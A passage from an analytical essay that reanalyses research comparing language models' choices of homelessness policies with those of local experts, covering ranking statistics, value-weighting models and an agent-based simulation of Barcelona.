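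The rankings contain even less signal. The variance of tau for two random rankings of $n$ options is $2(2n+5)/9n(n-1)$, which is 0.241 for four options. The average over ten scenarios therefore has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.241/10} \approx 0.155$, and an average within about 0.3 of zero is hard to tell from chance. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4.1's average tau on local scenarios was 0.20 with the Johannesburg expert and 0.10 with the South Bend expert. On universal scenarios it was 0.13 and 0.33, and the two experts' average with each other was 0.07. Only 0.33 is statistically significant at the usual threshold, and barely. With five such figures, the probability that at least one would be that far from zero by chance is about 1 in 6.

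In the first version's South Bend result, the model and the expert agreed on 60 per cent of top choices, but tau was only 0.10. Le Coz and colleagues read this as a sign that the two had different priorities for the remaining options. However, judges who shared 60 per cent of their top choices and ranked the other options independently would average a tau of 0.23. The observed value is little more than one standard error below that, so it shows at most that the model and the expert had little in common beyond the top choice, not that their priorities were opposed.

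### What changed between the two versions

Le Coz and colleagues published the first version in September 2025 and a revised one in January 2026. The first version relied on one expert per city. In the revision, a second expert also ranked the local scenarios, which let the researchers report how much two people who know the same city agree.

Adding an expert in each city changed how the cities ranked by agreement with GPT-4.1. The model had matched the South Bend expert 60 per cent of the time and the Johannesburg expert 50 per cent. If those figures stayed the same, the new averages of 50 and 55 per cent imply that it matched the second South Bend expert 40 per cent of the time and the second Johannesburg expert 60 per cent. The first version had reported somewhat closer agreement between models and the two experts in the Global North, but for GPT-4.1 that pattern disappeared with the added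 experts. On the universal scenarios, agreement between experts fell from 40 per cent for two people to 33 per cent for three.

The revision also replaced the method for comparing the models' written justifications. The first version used ROUGE-L, which scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, allowing gaps. The models seemed to justify their choices differently, but ROUGE-L gives a low score to "prevents deaths from cold" and "keeps people alive in winter", which state the same reason in different words. The revised paper uses Sentence-BERT, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning and then compares the lists. Pairs of models now scored between 0.71 and 0.84, and their justifications appeared similar.

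The new measure suits the purpose better, but it can err in the other direction by overstating agreement. Two justifications about the same shelter, in the same city, with the same budget, will share much of their meaning even if one supports the shelter and the other opposes it. Scoring justifications that defend different options in the same scenario would test for this problem. If those also scored near 0.8, the reported similarity would reflect the shared subject and be weak evidence of shared reasons.

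Another addition explains why the authors do not consider the evaluation circular, a natural worry because GPT-4.1 both wrote the options and chose between them. The paper's overall claim also became more modest. The first abstract described "promising potential" for language models in social policymaking. The second describes an exploratory analysis that found variation between models and local experts, and suggests that models may offer useful insights if people who know the place are involved.

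### Telling a model where it is

Le Coz and colleagues suspected that experts and models differ partly because experts think about a particular place. To test this, they compared the top choices of the four models not made by OpenAI with those of a Johannesburg expert on 10 local and 10 universal scenarios. Each model answered once with the ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that also named Johannesburg as the setting and asked the model to take the location into account.

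The models generally matched the expert more often on local scenarios than on universal ones, and more often with the added sentences than without them. The improvement on universal scenarios makes sense because an expert who has spent years in Johannesburg may well picture that city when a scenario names none, and the added sentences give the model the same context. The improvement on local scenarios is more surprising, since the text already contained the city's politics, money and history. The models apparently gave this information too little weight until the prompt drew attention to it.

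Le Coz and colleagues report this result as a chart and describe only its direction. Each match moves a model's score by 10 percentage points, and all four models faced the same expert and the same 20 scenarios, so a few unusual scenarios could produce the whole pattern. The experiment also didn't include a prompt that named the wrong city, so it's possible that any request to think harder about the setting would have helped. Still, the two sentences are easy to add, and a charity that consults a model would be sensible to include them.

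### Ranking real households in St. Louis

Policy scenarios are about which programme to fund, but once a programme exists, someone must also decide who gets a place in it. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested models on that decision, using records of 1,584 households that sought help with homelessness in St. Louis, Missouri, between 2021 and 2024.

Local services there use questionnaires to score how vulnerable each household is. The best known is the VI-SPDAT, which has separate forms for single adults, families and young people. Pokharel and colleagues gave a model the answers of two households at a time and asked which should receive the more intensive help. They did this for about 40 per cent of possible pairs, then combined the results into one ranking with a method that gives a household more credit for being chosen over households that are often chosen.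 To keep the records private, they ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, on their own computers. Each model produced two rankings of each group.

The table uses Spearman's rank correlation, another measure on which 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Group | Households | Llama, first run against second | DeepSeek, first run against second | Llama against VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek against VI-SPDAT |
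|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18 and −0.19 | 0.12 and 0.07 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07 and −0.20 | 0.22 and 0.17 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15 and −0.16 | 0.06 and 0.04 |

A family near the top of the list on one run could easily be near the bottom on the next, even though nothing about the family had changed. The choice of pairs sampled in each run may explain part of this, but each single adult was in about 130 comparisons per run, which should average out most of that effect. The reasons behind the rankings were also unstable. Among single adults, living in a car shifted Llama's ranking slightly in one direction on the first run and in the opposite direction on the second.

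Researchers have criticised the VI-SPDAT for bias and for oversimplifying people's needs, so Pokharel and colleagues also checked how well each ranking predicted which households caseworkers placed in intensive programmes. They calculated the probability that a household that received a place ranked above one that did not, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored 0.69, Llama about 0.62 and DeepSeek about 0.52. For families and young people, all the rankings, including the official ones, scored between 0.51 and 0.57. Places depend heavily on what housing is free that week, so no ranking could have predicted them well.

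Models looked more consistent in a smaller experiment. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared ten published pairs of household profiles, ten times each. A model usually gave the same answer each time it saw a pair. When the models saw only predictions of who would become homeless again, all but GPT-3.5 favoured the household with the lower risk, although homeless services in the United States are supposed to put the most vulnerable first. Repeating a question would not have exposed this departure from the policy, because the models made it consistently.

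In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) measured two kinds of inconsistency in three small models, using the same St. Louis records. A model is inconsistent within a run if it ranks household A above B, B above C and C above A, and inconsistent between runs if its final ranking changes. Llama was the least inconsistent within runs on every dataset, while Qwen was the least inconsistent between runs but usually the most inconsistent within them. The choice of the most consistent model therefore depends on which kind of inconsistency is measured.

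Choosing among four written policies is easier than ranking hundreds of households, so the instability found in St. Louis may not appear in the homelessness benchmark. An evaluator can check by giving a model each scenario several times, with the options in a different order each time, before comparing its choices with any expert's.

### Newer models and other panels

The models in these homelessness studies date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced all of them. The percentages may therefore not hold for the models that a city would use now. Running the 170 scenarios on a current model would be quick, but finding enough experts to rank them is harder.

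*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a larger panel of 179 leading economists who had voted on 885 propositions, many of them about policy. For each proposition, the models chose one of five answers, from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". They matched the economists' most common answer between 45 per cent (Grok 4.1) and 65 per cent (Gemini 3.0 Flash) of the time. A panel's most common vote is a steadier benchmark than one person's ranking, because individual quirks tend to cancel out.

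The models did worse on recent propositions, but about 74 per cent of the yearly decline disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for the economists' disagreement and uncertainty, and the remainder was not statistically significant. On this evidence, models match experts least where experts are divided, and the homelessness scenarios are dilemmas by design. The gap was widest for health, education and welfare, where the models answered "Agree" 72 per cent of the time and the economists 40 per cent. However, choosing between programmes is a different task from voting on a proposition, and a model's tendency to agree with whatever it reads would matter less when it has four options to choose from.

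*EuroExec* (2026) tested six newer leading models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on the kinds of business decisions that European executives make. All six fell short of human experts. Raters, who did not know which model had written each answer, judged that the human experts had solved 92 per cent of their questions. The comparison is approximate because the experts answered a separate set of 33 questions, while the full test had 413.

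The public's choices are another possible standard. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) tested models against the choices that people in Chile made between pairs of policy proposals. Across its main set of conditions, the models agreed with a person's choice 53 to 61 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. A simple statistical rule based on each proposal's popularity with other people did better.

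## Which capabilities models and experts put first

Le Coz and colleagues counted the capability labels on the policies that the experts and GPT-4.1 put first. The experts often chose policies that restore practical reason, such as skills training or participatory governance, or policies that restore affiliation, such as peer support or community integration. GPT-4.1 more often chose policies that protect life, bodily health and bodily integrity. Le Coz and colleagues read this as a form of risk aversion, in which the model puts immediate physical safety first while the experts are readier to balance safety against people's long-term independence and their ties with others.

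The paper shows these capability profiles in a chart, and its text gives the direction of the difference but no percentages. The chart covers only one model, GPT-4.1, so it cannot show that language models in general share the tendency. The model's profile and the experts' profile may also cover different sets of scenarios. The caption in the paper's first version refers to "all scenarios", but the experts ranked only 40 of the 170. If GPT-4.1's profile covers all 170, part of the difference could come from scenarios that no expert saw, including every one about Macau.

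### Two disagreements

In a South Bend scenario called "Safe-Parking for Vehicle Dwellers", a non-profit must decide how to help people living in their vehicles. The expert chose "Conversion-to-Housing Incentive Grants", which would help them move into stable rooms, while GPT-4.1 chose a monitored parking lot. Le Coz and colleagues see the grants as a long-term expansion of capabilities, and the parking lot as typical of the model's preference for measures that reduce danger immediately and on a large scale.

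The paper doesn't print the labels for these two options, but neither option is obviously about practical reason or affiliation. A monitored lot protects bodily integrity by making assault less likely. A room does too, and it also serves bodily health and perhaps control over one's environment. The two policies differ most clearly in how soon the help arrives and how long it lasts, which a capability profile doesn't record.

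The general finding fits even less well with a Johannesburg scenario about an open-air drug scene, which Le Coz and colleagues discuss only in the first version. The expert's first choice was a "Broken Windows" policing surge, named after the theory that cracking down on minor disorder prevents serious crime. GPT-4.1 ranked the surge last and chose a supervised consumption site, where people take drugs with staff present to respond to overdoses. Its justification was that the site "saves most lives" and that policing "risks rights for limited gain".

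The policing surge is labelled bodily integrity, one of the three capabilities that GPT-4.1 is supposed to favour more than the experts do. The consumption site is labelled life and bodily health. Both judges therefore chose physical safety, but they disagreed about whose safety mattered most and whether police or health workers should protect it. The expert's choice does not count towards practical reason or affiliation, and GPT-4.1's objection about rights is hard to describe as a concern with survival alone. One scenario cannot overturn a pattern across dozens, but this one shows that opposite policies can both count as prioritising physical safety.

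### Chosen labels and offered labels

A judge can choose a capability only when an option offers it. Suppose health labels appear on 60 options and a model chooses 24 of them, while affiliation labels appear on 20 options and the model chooses 8. The model chose 40 per cent of the options in each group (24/60 and 8/20), so these figures don't show that it prefers either capability, even though the raw count for health is three times as high.

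In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, a study of medical decisions, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) make this correction by dividing the number of times a model chose a value by the number of dilemmas that offered it. They call the result a "normalized win rate". The correction matters less for the homelessness benchmark than for most, because Le Coz and colleagues checked that the capabilities were balanced across its 680 options. However, the capabilities may still be unbalanced in the 40 options that one expert ranked for a city.

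Options with several labels can also distort a profile. GPT-4.1's choice of the consumption site added one count each to life and bodily health, while the expert's choice of a policing surge added one count to bodily integrity. If options about survival usually carry two labels and options about planning one's life carry one, a judge who chooses both kinds equally often will seem to favour survival by two to one. An evaluator can avoid this by splitting one point among each chosen option's labels.

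Even a corrected rate is unreliable when a capability appears only a few times. If each option has one label and the labels are evenly spread, an expert who ranks 20 scenarios sees each capability about eight times. A judge with no preferences would choose a given capability 25 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. For a model that answers all 170 scenarios, each capability appears 68 times and the margin falls to about 10 points.

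### Estimating a weight for each capability

A win rate also depends on the competition. Affiliation will win less often if the scenario's author usually sets it against saving lives than if its rivals are play and other species. A choice model deals with this by giving each capability a weight and estimating all the weights together from the sets of options that the judge saw. Let $x_{jk}$ be 1 if option $j$ carries the label for capability $k$, and 0 if it does not, and let $w_k$ be the judge's weight for that capability. The probability that the judge chooses option $j$ from four is

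$$P(j) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_k w_k x_{jk}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{4} \exp\left(\sum_k w_k x_{mk}\right)}.$$

A computer then searches for the weights that make the judge's actual choices most probable.

Suppose each option has one label, and $\exp(w_k)$ is 4 for life, 2 for practical reason, 2 for affiliation and 1 for everything else. If a scenario offers life, practical reason, affiliation and play, the judge chooses affiliation with probability 2/(4 + 2 + 2 + 1), or 22 per cent. If it offers affiliation, play, other species and emotions, the probability is 2/(2 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 40 per cent. Affiliation's win rate nearly doubles because the other options have lower weights, even though the judge values affiliation equally in both scenarios.

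*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-option version of this model on 50 medical dilemmas. It estimates weights for four values standard in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Each option receives +1 for a value it promotes, −1 for one it violates and 0 otherwise. Negative scores would also be useful in housing policy. In the Barcelona scenario, the container homes could score +1 for bodily health and −1 for other species, because they might replace the neighbours' gardens.

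To fit such a model, an evaluator needs the labels on every option, including those the judge rejected, and a record of which options appeared together. The scenarios also have to combine the capabilities in varied ways. If life and bodily health always appear on the same options, as they do on the consumption site, the evaluator can't estimate their weights separately, even with more data. Full rankings give more information than first choices, because each ranking of four options contains three choices: the best of four, the best of the remaining three and the better of the last two. Asking an AI model the same question again adds little if it always gives the same answer.

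There is probably too little data from each expert to build individual profiles. Chandak and colleagues had 25 physicians each decide 50 dilemmas, and a statistical test could rule out equal weights on the four values for only 11 of the physicians. An expert on homelessness who ranked 10 or 20 scenarios gives much less evidence about ten capabilities. Pooling the experts' rankings would help, but it would hide the differences between experts.

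The weights will also reflect anything that tends to accompany a label. If the health options in the benchmark are usually cheaper or quicker, a judge who prefers cheap, quick policies will seem to value health. An evaluator can reduce this problem by adding cost, speed and the number of people helped to the statistical model as separate variables, which again requires more scenarios.

### Priorities in other kinds of decision

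Other researchers have measured newer models' priorities in medicine and in allocating work. They didn't use Nussbaum's list, so their results are only roughly comparable with GPT-4.1's choices on homelessness.

Chandak and colleagues come closest to repeating the finding. They compared 12 models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with their panel of US physicians. When the weights were scaled to total 100 per cent, the physicians as a group gave autonomy 43.7 per cent, while four models (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) gave it between 6.1 and 12.8 per cent. Autonomy in medicine resembles practical reason because both concern people's control over their own lives. These four models therefore differ from human experts in roughly the way that GPT-4.1 did. The other eight fell within the range of the individual physicians, although a different statistical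 method flagged several of them as outliers too.

Chandak and colleagues put each dilemma to each of these models ten times, and a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in about 82 per cent of the dilemmas. The physicians were much more divided. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70 per cent of them chose the same option. Although the models' recommendations were consistent, their written explanations discussed most of the values on both sides. An explanation that mentions dignity and community as well as safety is therefore weak evidence that dignity and community had much effect on the model's recommendation.

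Zhao and colleagues gave 11 models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, 208 dilemmas about patients with rare diseases, each with two defensible options. Every model chose justice more often than any other value, at rates from 57 to 70 per cent (about 69 per cent for GPT-4.1). Justice here most often meant sharing resources equally, for example by questioning a therapy that would consume a disproportionate part of a health budget. When respecting the patient's wishes conflicted directly with serving the patient's health, the models usually chose the patient's wishes, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to put the body first. The preference for equal shares does fit Le Coz and colleagues' other observation that GPT-4.1 favoured policies with broad coverage. Zhao and colleagues did not give doctors the same dilemmas, so we cannot tell from their results whether models differ from experts.

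When models hand out work, they seem to give equality much less weight. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign tasks to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. Each task counted as a chance to work. After every round, the allocating model received the group's return on investment and its Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every recipient has had the same number of tasks and approaches 1 when one recipient has had them all. Most models favoured the productive recipients. On an equality score of 1 minus the Gini coefficient, GPT-4.1 scored 0.48, compared with 0.82 for random assignment. Its return was nearly twice that of random assignment but half that of a rule that always used the best performers. Limiting the length of the models' answers made the allocations more unequal, while threats or temptations in the prompt could make them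 more equal.

Pokharel and colleagues' St. Louis study of homeless households also found that the models had no stable priority. When given only the facts about two households, the models favoured the more vulnerable one in some pairs and the one with better prospects in others.

GPT-4.1 favoured physical safety in homelessness policy, equal shares in rare-disease care and productive recipients in the allocation of tasks. These studies therefore do not support a single ordering of values that models apply across subjects, and a city that wants to know what a model favours in housing will have to test it on that subject.

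### What could explain the difference

By Nussbaum's wording, skills training and participatory governance would belong under control over one's environment. Reclassifying them that way would weaken the claim that the experts favour practical reason, even though the experts' choices would be the same.

To measure the effect of relabelling, Chandak and colleagues had eight physicians label the medical dilemmas again without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the originals 70 per cent of the time. When the weights were recalculated from the same choices with the new labels, the top value stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, and the full order of the four values for only 2. The order of the models by their distance from the physicians was much more stable, with a Kendall's tau of 0.79. If relabelling capabilities has similar effects, the claim that GPT-4.1 and the experts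 have different priorities is safer than any claim about which capability each of them puts first.

**The role in the prompt.** Le Coz and colleagues told the models to act as an expert policymaker, while the experts answered from their own work with non-profits. Someone who imagines being responsible for deaths on the street this winter might well choose the safer option. Zhao and colleagues found that the decision-maker named in a dilemma was strongly associated with the value that models chose. The association was 0.50 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, compared with 0.07 for which model was answering. For the GPT models, the odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times as high when the decision-maker was an individual as when it was a committee.

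Zhao and colleagues did not vary the decision-maker within the same dilemma, which weakens this evidence. About 91 per cent of the GPT models' responses to dilemmas with a justice option involved a committee as decision-maker. The models may therefore have rejected autonomy in committee dilemmas because justice, the value they favoured most, was more often an alternative there. An evaluator could test the effect of the role directly by giving a model the same homelessness scenarios and asking it to decide as a policymaker, a social worker and a shelter resident in turn.

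Models may favour results that are quick and easy to count. The monitored parking lot would help people sooner than a move into permanent rooms, and "saves most lives" appeals to something a city can count more easily than friendships or a person's control over their plans. Some indirect evidence suggests that models lean towards the obvious answer. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on published findings from economics and social science and found that they failed systematically where the true effect of a policy was counter-intuitive. A model with that weakness might undervalue a programme whose benefits arrive late or indirectly.

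Either speed or physical safety could explain GPT-4.1's choices in the two printed cases. A benchmark could distinguish between these explanations by including fast options for affiliation, such as a drop-in café that opens next week, and slow options for health, such as a clinic that takes three years to build. If GPT-4.1 chose the café over the clinic, speed would be the better explanation.

**Training data.** Le Coz and colleagues hypothesize that training data influences the models' priorities, but their experiments do not test this. The hypothesis is plausible because writing about homelessness may well discuss deaths, illness and cold nights more than friendship. Outsiders cannot check, since OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's training data. Evidence from the medical studies is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that 11 models from seven developers made similar choices, which could be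 because the models had learned from similar text or because GPT-4.1 wrote all the dilemmas. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, the models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, so similar training text evidently does not always lead to the same priorities.

**Safety training.** Developers train models to avoid causing harm, and this might also lead them to prefer policies that prevent harm. There is little evidence for this. Chandak and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of the values it wants its models to have. Anthropic asks them to weigh protection from harm, but also autonomy, individual wellbeing and equal treatment, so the description does not obviously favour safety. The Johannesburg case also counts somewhat against this explanation, because a model that had merely learned to avoid anything dangerous or controversial would be unlikely to advocate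 a site for taking illegal drugs. Some developers publish versions of their models from before and after this training, and running the benchmark on both would be a more direct test.

The difference may come as much from the experts as from the model. The experts helped define the study's scope and approach, so some may have had the capability approach in mind when they ranked the policies. Their field also encourages the priorities they expressed. *The Capabilities Approach to Homelessness*, by Giraudier, Poulain and colleagues, reviewed 40 studies and found that they stressed people's need to express their identity, develop personal resources and form supportive relationships. Night staff at a shelter or doctors in an emergency department might have made choices closer to GPT-4.1's.

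Experience may also give experts a different idea of what a policy will achieve. Pokharel and colleagues cite their earlier finding that caseworkers sometimes gave intensive help to less vulnerable households, who then gained more from it. An expert who chooses grants over a parking lot may give safety as much weight as the model does but expect the lot to leave people in their vehicles. To tell whether such a choice reflects different values or a different forecast, researchers would have to ask the experts what they expected each policy to do.

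## Simulating what a policy does to capabilities

A capability label records a policy's purpose, which the policy may fail to achieve. To estimate policies' effects, researchers have built two agent-based models of homelessness in Barcelona. These models simulate many simple people, called agents, who act by rules, and the researcher observes the overall result. Le Coz and colleagues used one to compare policies from the homelessness benchmark, but it measures how far agents satisfy their needs rather than what they are able to do. The other covers access to doctors and counts the actions open to each agent, which is closer to Nussbaum's idea of a capability. Georgina Curto, a researcher at the United Nations University in Macau, is an author of both studies.

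### A table of needs and actions

Le Coz and colleagues adapted a model that Aguilera, Montes and colleagues presented in *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* (2024) to study how six laws affect wealth inequality. Its agents have 14 needs, taken from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy and sorted into four groups:

- physiological: food, shelter, sleep and health
- safety: clothing, financial security, employment and education
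- belonging: family, friendship and intimacy
- esteem: freedom, status and self-esteem

Each need has a level between 0 and 1. The level falls slightly every simulated hour and rises when the agent does something that satisfies the need. A table with 14 rows and 11 columns sets how far each action satisfies each need. This is part of the table for homeless agents:

| Need | Go to reception centre | Sleep on the street | Study | Beg | Leisure |
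|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Shelter | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sleep | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Financial security | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Employment | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Family | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendship | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Status | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The other six actions are buying groceries, going to hospital, shopping, stealing food, stealing clothes and going to prison.

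Several of these numbers are hard to defend. A reception centre provides shelter but no sleep, so agents can only recover sleep on the street. Begging satisfies the need for employment as much as studying does, and it brings nearly as much status as leisure. The family row is zero for all 11 actions, so nothing an agent does helps meet its need for family.

Aguilera and colleagues based the population of their 2024 model on Barcelona's demographic data, but they set the numbers that drive the agents' behaviour by judgement and adjusted them in trial runs until the agents' wealth, actions and needs looked reasonable. This is a familiar weakness of agent-based models. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews decades of criticism that these models often reflect the modeller's assumptions more than the way people behave.

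### One agent, one hour

Suppose a homeless agent's level for shelter is 0.40 and all its other needs are at 0.70. According to the description that Le Coz and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, the language model that edits the table, the agent first finds its lowest need, $n^*$. It then takes the action $a$ with the highest entry in that row of the table $M$, and its level rises by 0.7 times the entry, up to a maximum of 1:

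$$\text{level}(n^*) \leftarrow \min\big(\text{level}(n^*) + 0.7\, M[n^*, a],\; 1\big).$$

Only the reception centre provides shelter, so the agent goes there and its shelter level becomes 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.89. The levels of its other needs fall a little, and in the next hour it attends to whichever need is lowest.

The paper's mathematical appendix has a different rule, in which the agent considers all its needs at once. It scores every action by

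$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{c} \text{Imp}(c) \sum_{n \in c} M[n, a]\,\big(1 - \text{level}(n)\big),$$

where $c$ runs over the four groups of needs and $\text{Imp}(c)$ is the importance the agent attaches to each group. With equal importance of 1 for every group, the reception centre scores 0.66 for the same agent. Studying scores 0.90, because it contributes to five needs. The agent therefore studies, even though shelter is its most pressing need. In the appendix, moreover, only the lowest need rises after an action. Since studying does nothing for shelter, the agent gains nothing from the hour.

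The two rules can send the same agent to different places, so the results could depend on which one the program used. The family row causes another problem because no action can raise the family level. If that level decays like the others, it should eventually become every agent's lowest need, and all 11 actions would then be worthless to an agent that looks only at its lowest need. But the homeless agents average about 0.82 on belonging before any policy. If that is the plain average of three needs, the family level must still be at least 3 × 0.82 − 2 = 0.46 after two simulated months, so either it hardly decays or the program differs from the printed rules.

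### Turning a policy into a table edit

To simulate a policy, Le Coz and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the policy's description and the whole table. In the prompt, they explained how the simulation works, listed Nussbaum's ten capabilities and asked for a new version of the table. DeepSeek-R1 had to change at least two to four entries, typically by 0.01 to 0.03, or by no more than 0.02 where the entry was zero. Le Coz and colleagues used a language model for this step because editing the table by hand is slow and hides the editor's value judgements.

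A plausible edit for the container homes in the first Barcelona scenario (my illustration, not the paper's) would raise the shelter that an agent gets from the reception centre from 0.70 to 0.73. The agent in the example above would then reach a shelter level of 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.73 = 0.911 instead of 0.89, an improvement of 0.021 for that hour.

The edit has to go there because the table has no action for obtaining a home or living in one. DeepSeek-R1 can represent a container for five years or a permanent flat with a standard lease only as a slightly better reception centre or a slightly better effect of another existing action. Edits to the table alone cannot reproduce one of the six laws in the 2024 model. That law gave every homeless agent a home after a month and changed the agent's status, which in turn changed what the agent could do.

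The limit of 0.03 also removes most of the information about a policy's size. A plan that houses 600 people and one that houses 50 both change a few entries by similar amounts, and the changes apply to all homeless agents. The model has to identify the needs the policy improves most and can't return the table unchanged, so even a useless policy will probably appear to have some benefits.

A small edit can have a large effect. An agent short of financial security gets 0.5 from either studying or begging. If an edit raises the value of studying to 0.51, every agent that considers only this need will study instead of begging. An edit can also harm a need it doesn't change directly, because agents cannot spend the same hour on two actions. Friendship, for instance, comes only from leisure, so a policy that makes studying more attractive could leave agents with fewer friends. This may explain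 why some policies lowered belonging in the results, but the paper omits the edited tables, so readers cannot check.

### Results for three Barcelona scenarios

Le Coz and colleagues simulated three Barcelona scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the expert had ranked different policies first. Each run had 80 agents and lasted 1,450 hourly steps, or about two months. For each policy, they compared ten runs using the edited table with ten using the original. The table in this section shows how much each policy changed the homeless agents' average levels, on the scale from 0 to 1.

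| Scenario | Policy chosen by | Physiological | Safety | Belonging | Esteem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.1 | +0.019 | +0.032 | +0.021 | +0.037 |
| 1 | Expert | −0.004 | +0.026 | −0.036 | +0.027 |
| 3 | GPT-4.1 | +0.012 | +0.031 | +0.012 | +0.036 |
| 3 | Expert | +0.011 | +0.030 | +0.009 | +0.035 |
| 5 | GPT-4.1 | +0.014 | +0.031 | +0.014 | +0.038 |
| 5 | Expert | +0.002 | +0.029 | −0.016 | +0.033 |

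In scenario 1, the choice between four ways to spend 24 million euros, GPT-4.1's policy raised belonging by 0.021, while the expert's lowered it by 0.036. In scenario 3, the two policies never differed by more than 0.003. Le Coz and colleagues concluded that GPT-4.1's policies met the agents' needs somewhat better overall, mainly because they avoided the losses in belonging.

The published p-values each compare one policy with no policy, so they do not test that conclusion. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if chance alone were at work. In scenario 1, for example, the physiological gain from GPT-4.1's policy has a p-value of 0.001, and the small loss from the expert's policy has one of 0.457. These p-values alone do not establish that GPT-4.1's policy did better than the expert's. As the blog post *the difference* (2005) explains, when one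 effect is statistically significant and another is not, the difference between them may not be significant.

The paper's appendix does contain enough information for an approximate direct comparison. In scenario 1, belonging averaged 0.842 under GPT-4.1's policy and 0.785 under the expert's, with standard deviations across runs of 0.015 and 0.012. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.015^2 + 0.012^2}{10}} \approx 0.006,$$

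so the gap of 0.057 is more than nine standard errors wide. The same calculation puts GPT-4.1's policy clearly ahead on all four groups of needs in scenario 1, and by roughly three to six standard errors in scenario 5. In scenario 3, no gap reaches one and a half standard errors. Within the simulation, then, GPT-4.1's policies did better in two scenarios out of three, and the evidence for this is stronger than the published p-values suggest.

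One of those p-values also appears to be wrong. Le Coz and colleagues report that the expert's policy in scenario 5 reduced belonging compared with no policy (p = 0.036). But the printed averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.3, which would be no evidence of harm.

### Why ten runs are not ten tests

All ten runs of a policy use the same edited table and differ only in their random numbers. The standard errors therefore measure how much chance events within the simulation affect the result, not whether DeepSeek-R1 translated the policy correctly. If the model raised the wrong entries for the expert's policy in scenario 1, more runs would only give a more precise estimate of the effects of those wrong entries.

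The results also look suspiciously alike. All six policies raised safety by 0.026 to 0.032 and esteem by 0.027 to 0.038. In every scenario, they cut the standard deviation of safety across runs from about 0.026 to 0.002 or less. In a real city, policies that experts and GPT-4.1 ranked differently would be unlikely to all have nearly the same effect on safety. More likely, almost any set of small improvements to the table produces this gain. Le Coz and colleagues could check by asking DeepSeek-R1 to edit the table for a policy unrelated to homelessness, such as repainting the city's buses. If safety still rose by about 0.03, the gain would come from the procedure rather than the policies.

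The starting levels are implausible too. Before any policy, the homeless agents average about 0.96 on safety, which includes employment and financial security, and 0.94 on esteem. By this measure, people sleeping on the street and begging have almost all the safety and esteem they need, and no housing policy could raise their average safety score by more than about 0.04.

Research on a related kind of simulation suggests that the wording of a prompt might matter a lot. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play a repeated game in which each player could cooperate with the other or betray them. Rewriting a player's description in a different layout, with the same meaning, changed how often GPT-5.2 cooperated by as much as 76 percentage points, but moved another model by only 1 point. A language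 model makes every decision in their simulations, whereas DeepSeek-R1 only edits the table before the agents start, but its edits could be just as sensitive to how the policy is phrased.

Ye and colleagues argue that claims about policy need the strongest robustness checks. They say even a simulation that only explores possibilities should show that its result does not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. Le Coz and colleagues varied the seed but report no variation in the prompt or the model that edits the table. To test whether GPT-4.1's choices still come out ahead, several models could edit the table repeatedly, using reworded versions of each policy. The wider field has not settled on a standard, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the word "nascent" to describe validation methods for simulations with language models as participants.

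Even with these checks, the simulation would measure needs rather than capabilities. An agent's food level would be the same whether it was fasting or starving. DeepSeek-R1 received Nussbaum's list as background, but the simulation has no row for practical reason, play or other species. The finding that GPT-4.1's policies did better therefore cannot show whether the experts were wrong to favour practical reason and affiliation.

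### Capabilities as the actions open to an agent

In *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development*, Aguilera, Osman and Curto (2025) had already criticised simulations in which Maslow's hierarchy alone drives behaviour. They consider this an oversimplification because the capability approach treats all capabilities as essential and does not rank them in a universal order. They instead propose a design based on a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of someone making a series of choices. At each step, the decision-maker is in some state and takes an action, which leads to a new state with a certain probability and brings a reward, a number for how good the result is for the decision-maker.

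The proposal assigns each part of the capability approach to a part of this process. The right-hand column gives the example of a sick person who wants to see a doctor.

| Capability approach | Markov decision process | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resources and personal characteristics | State | Local clinics; the person's health and registration |
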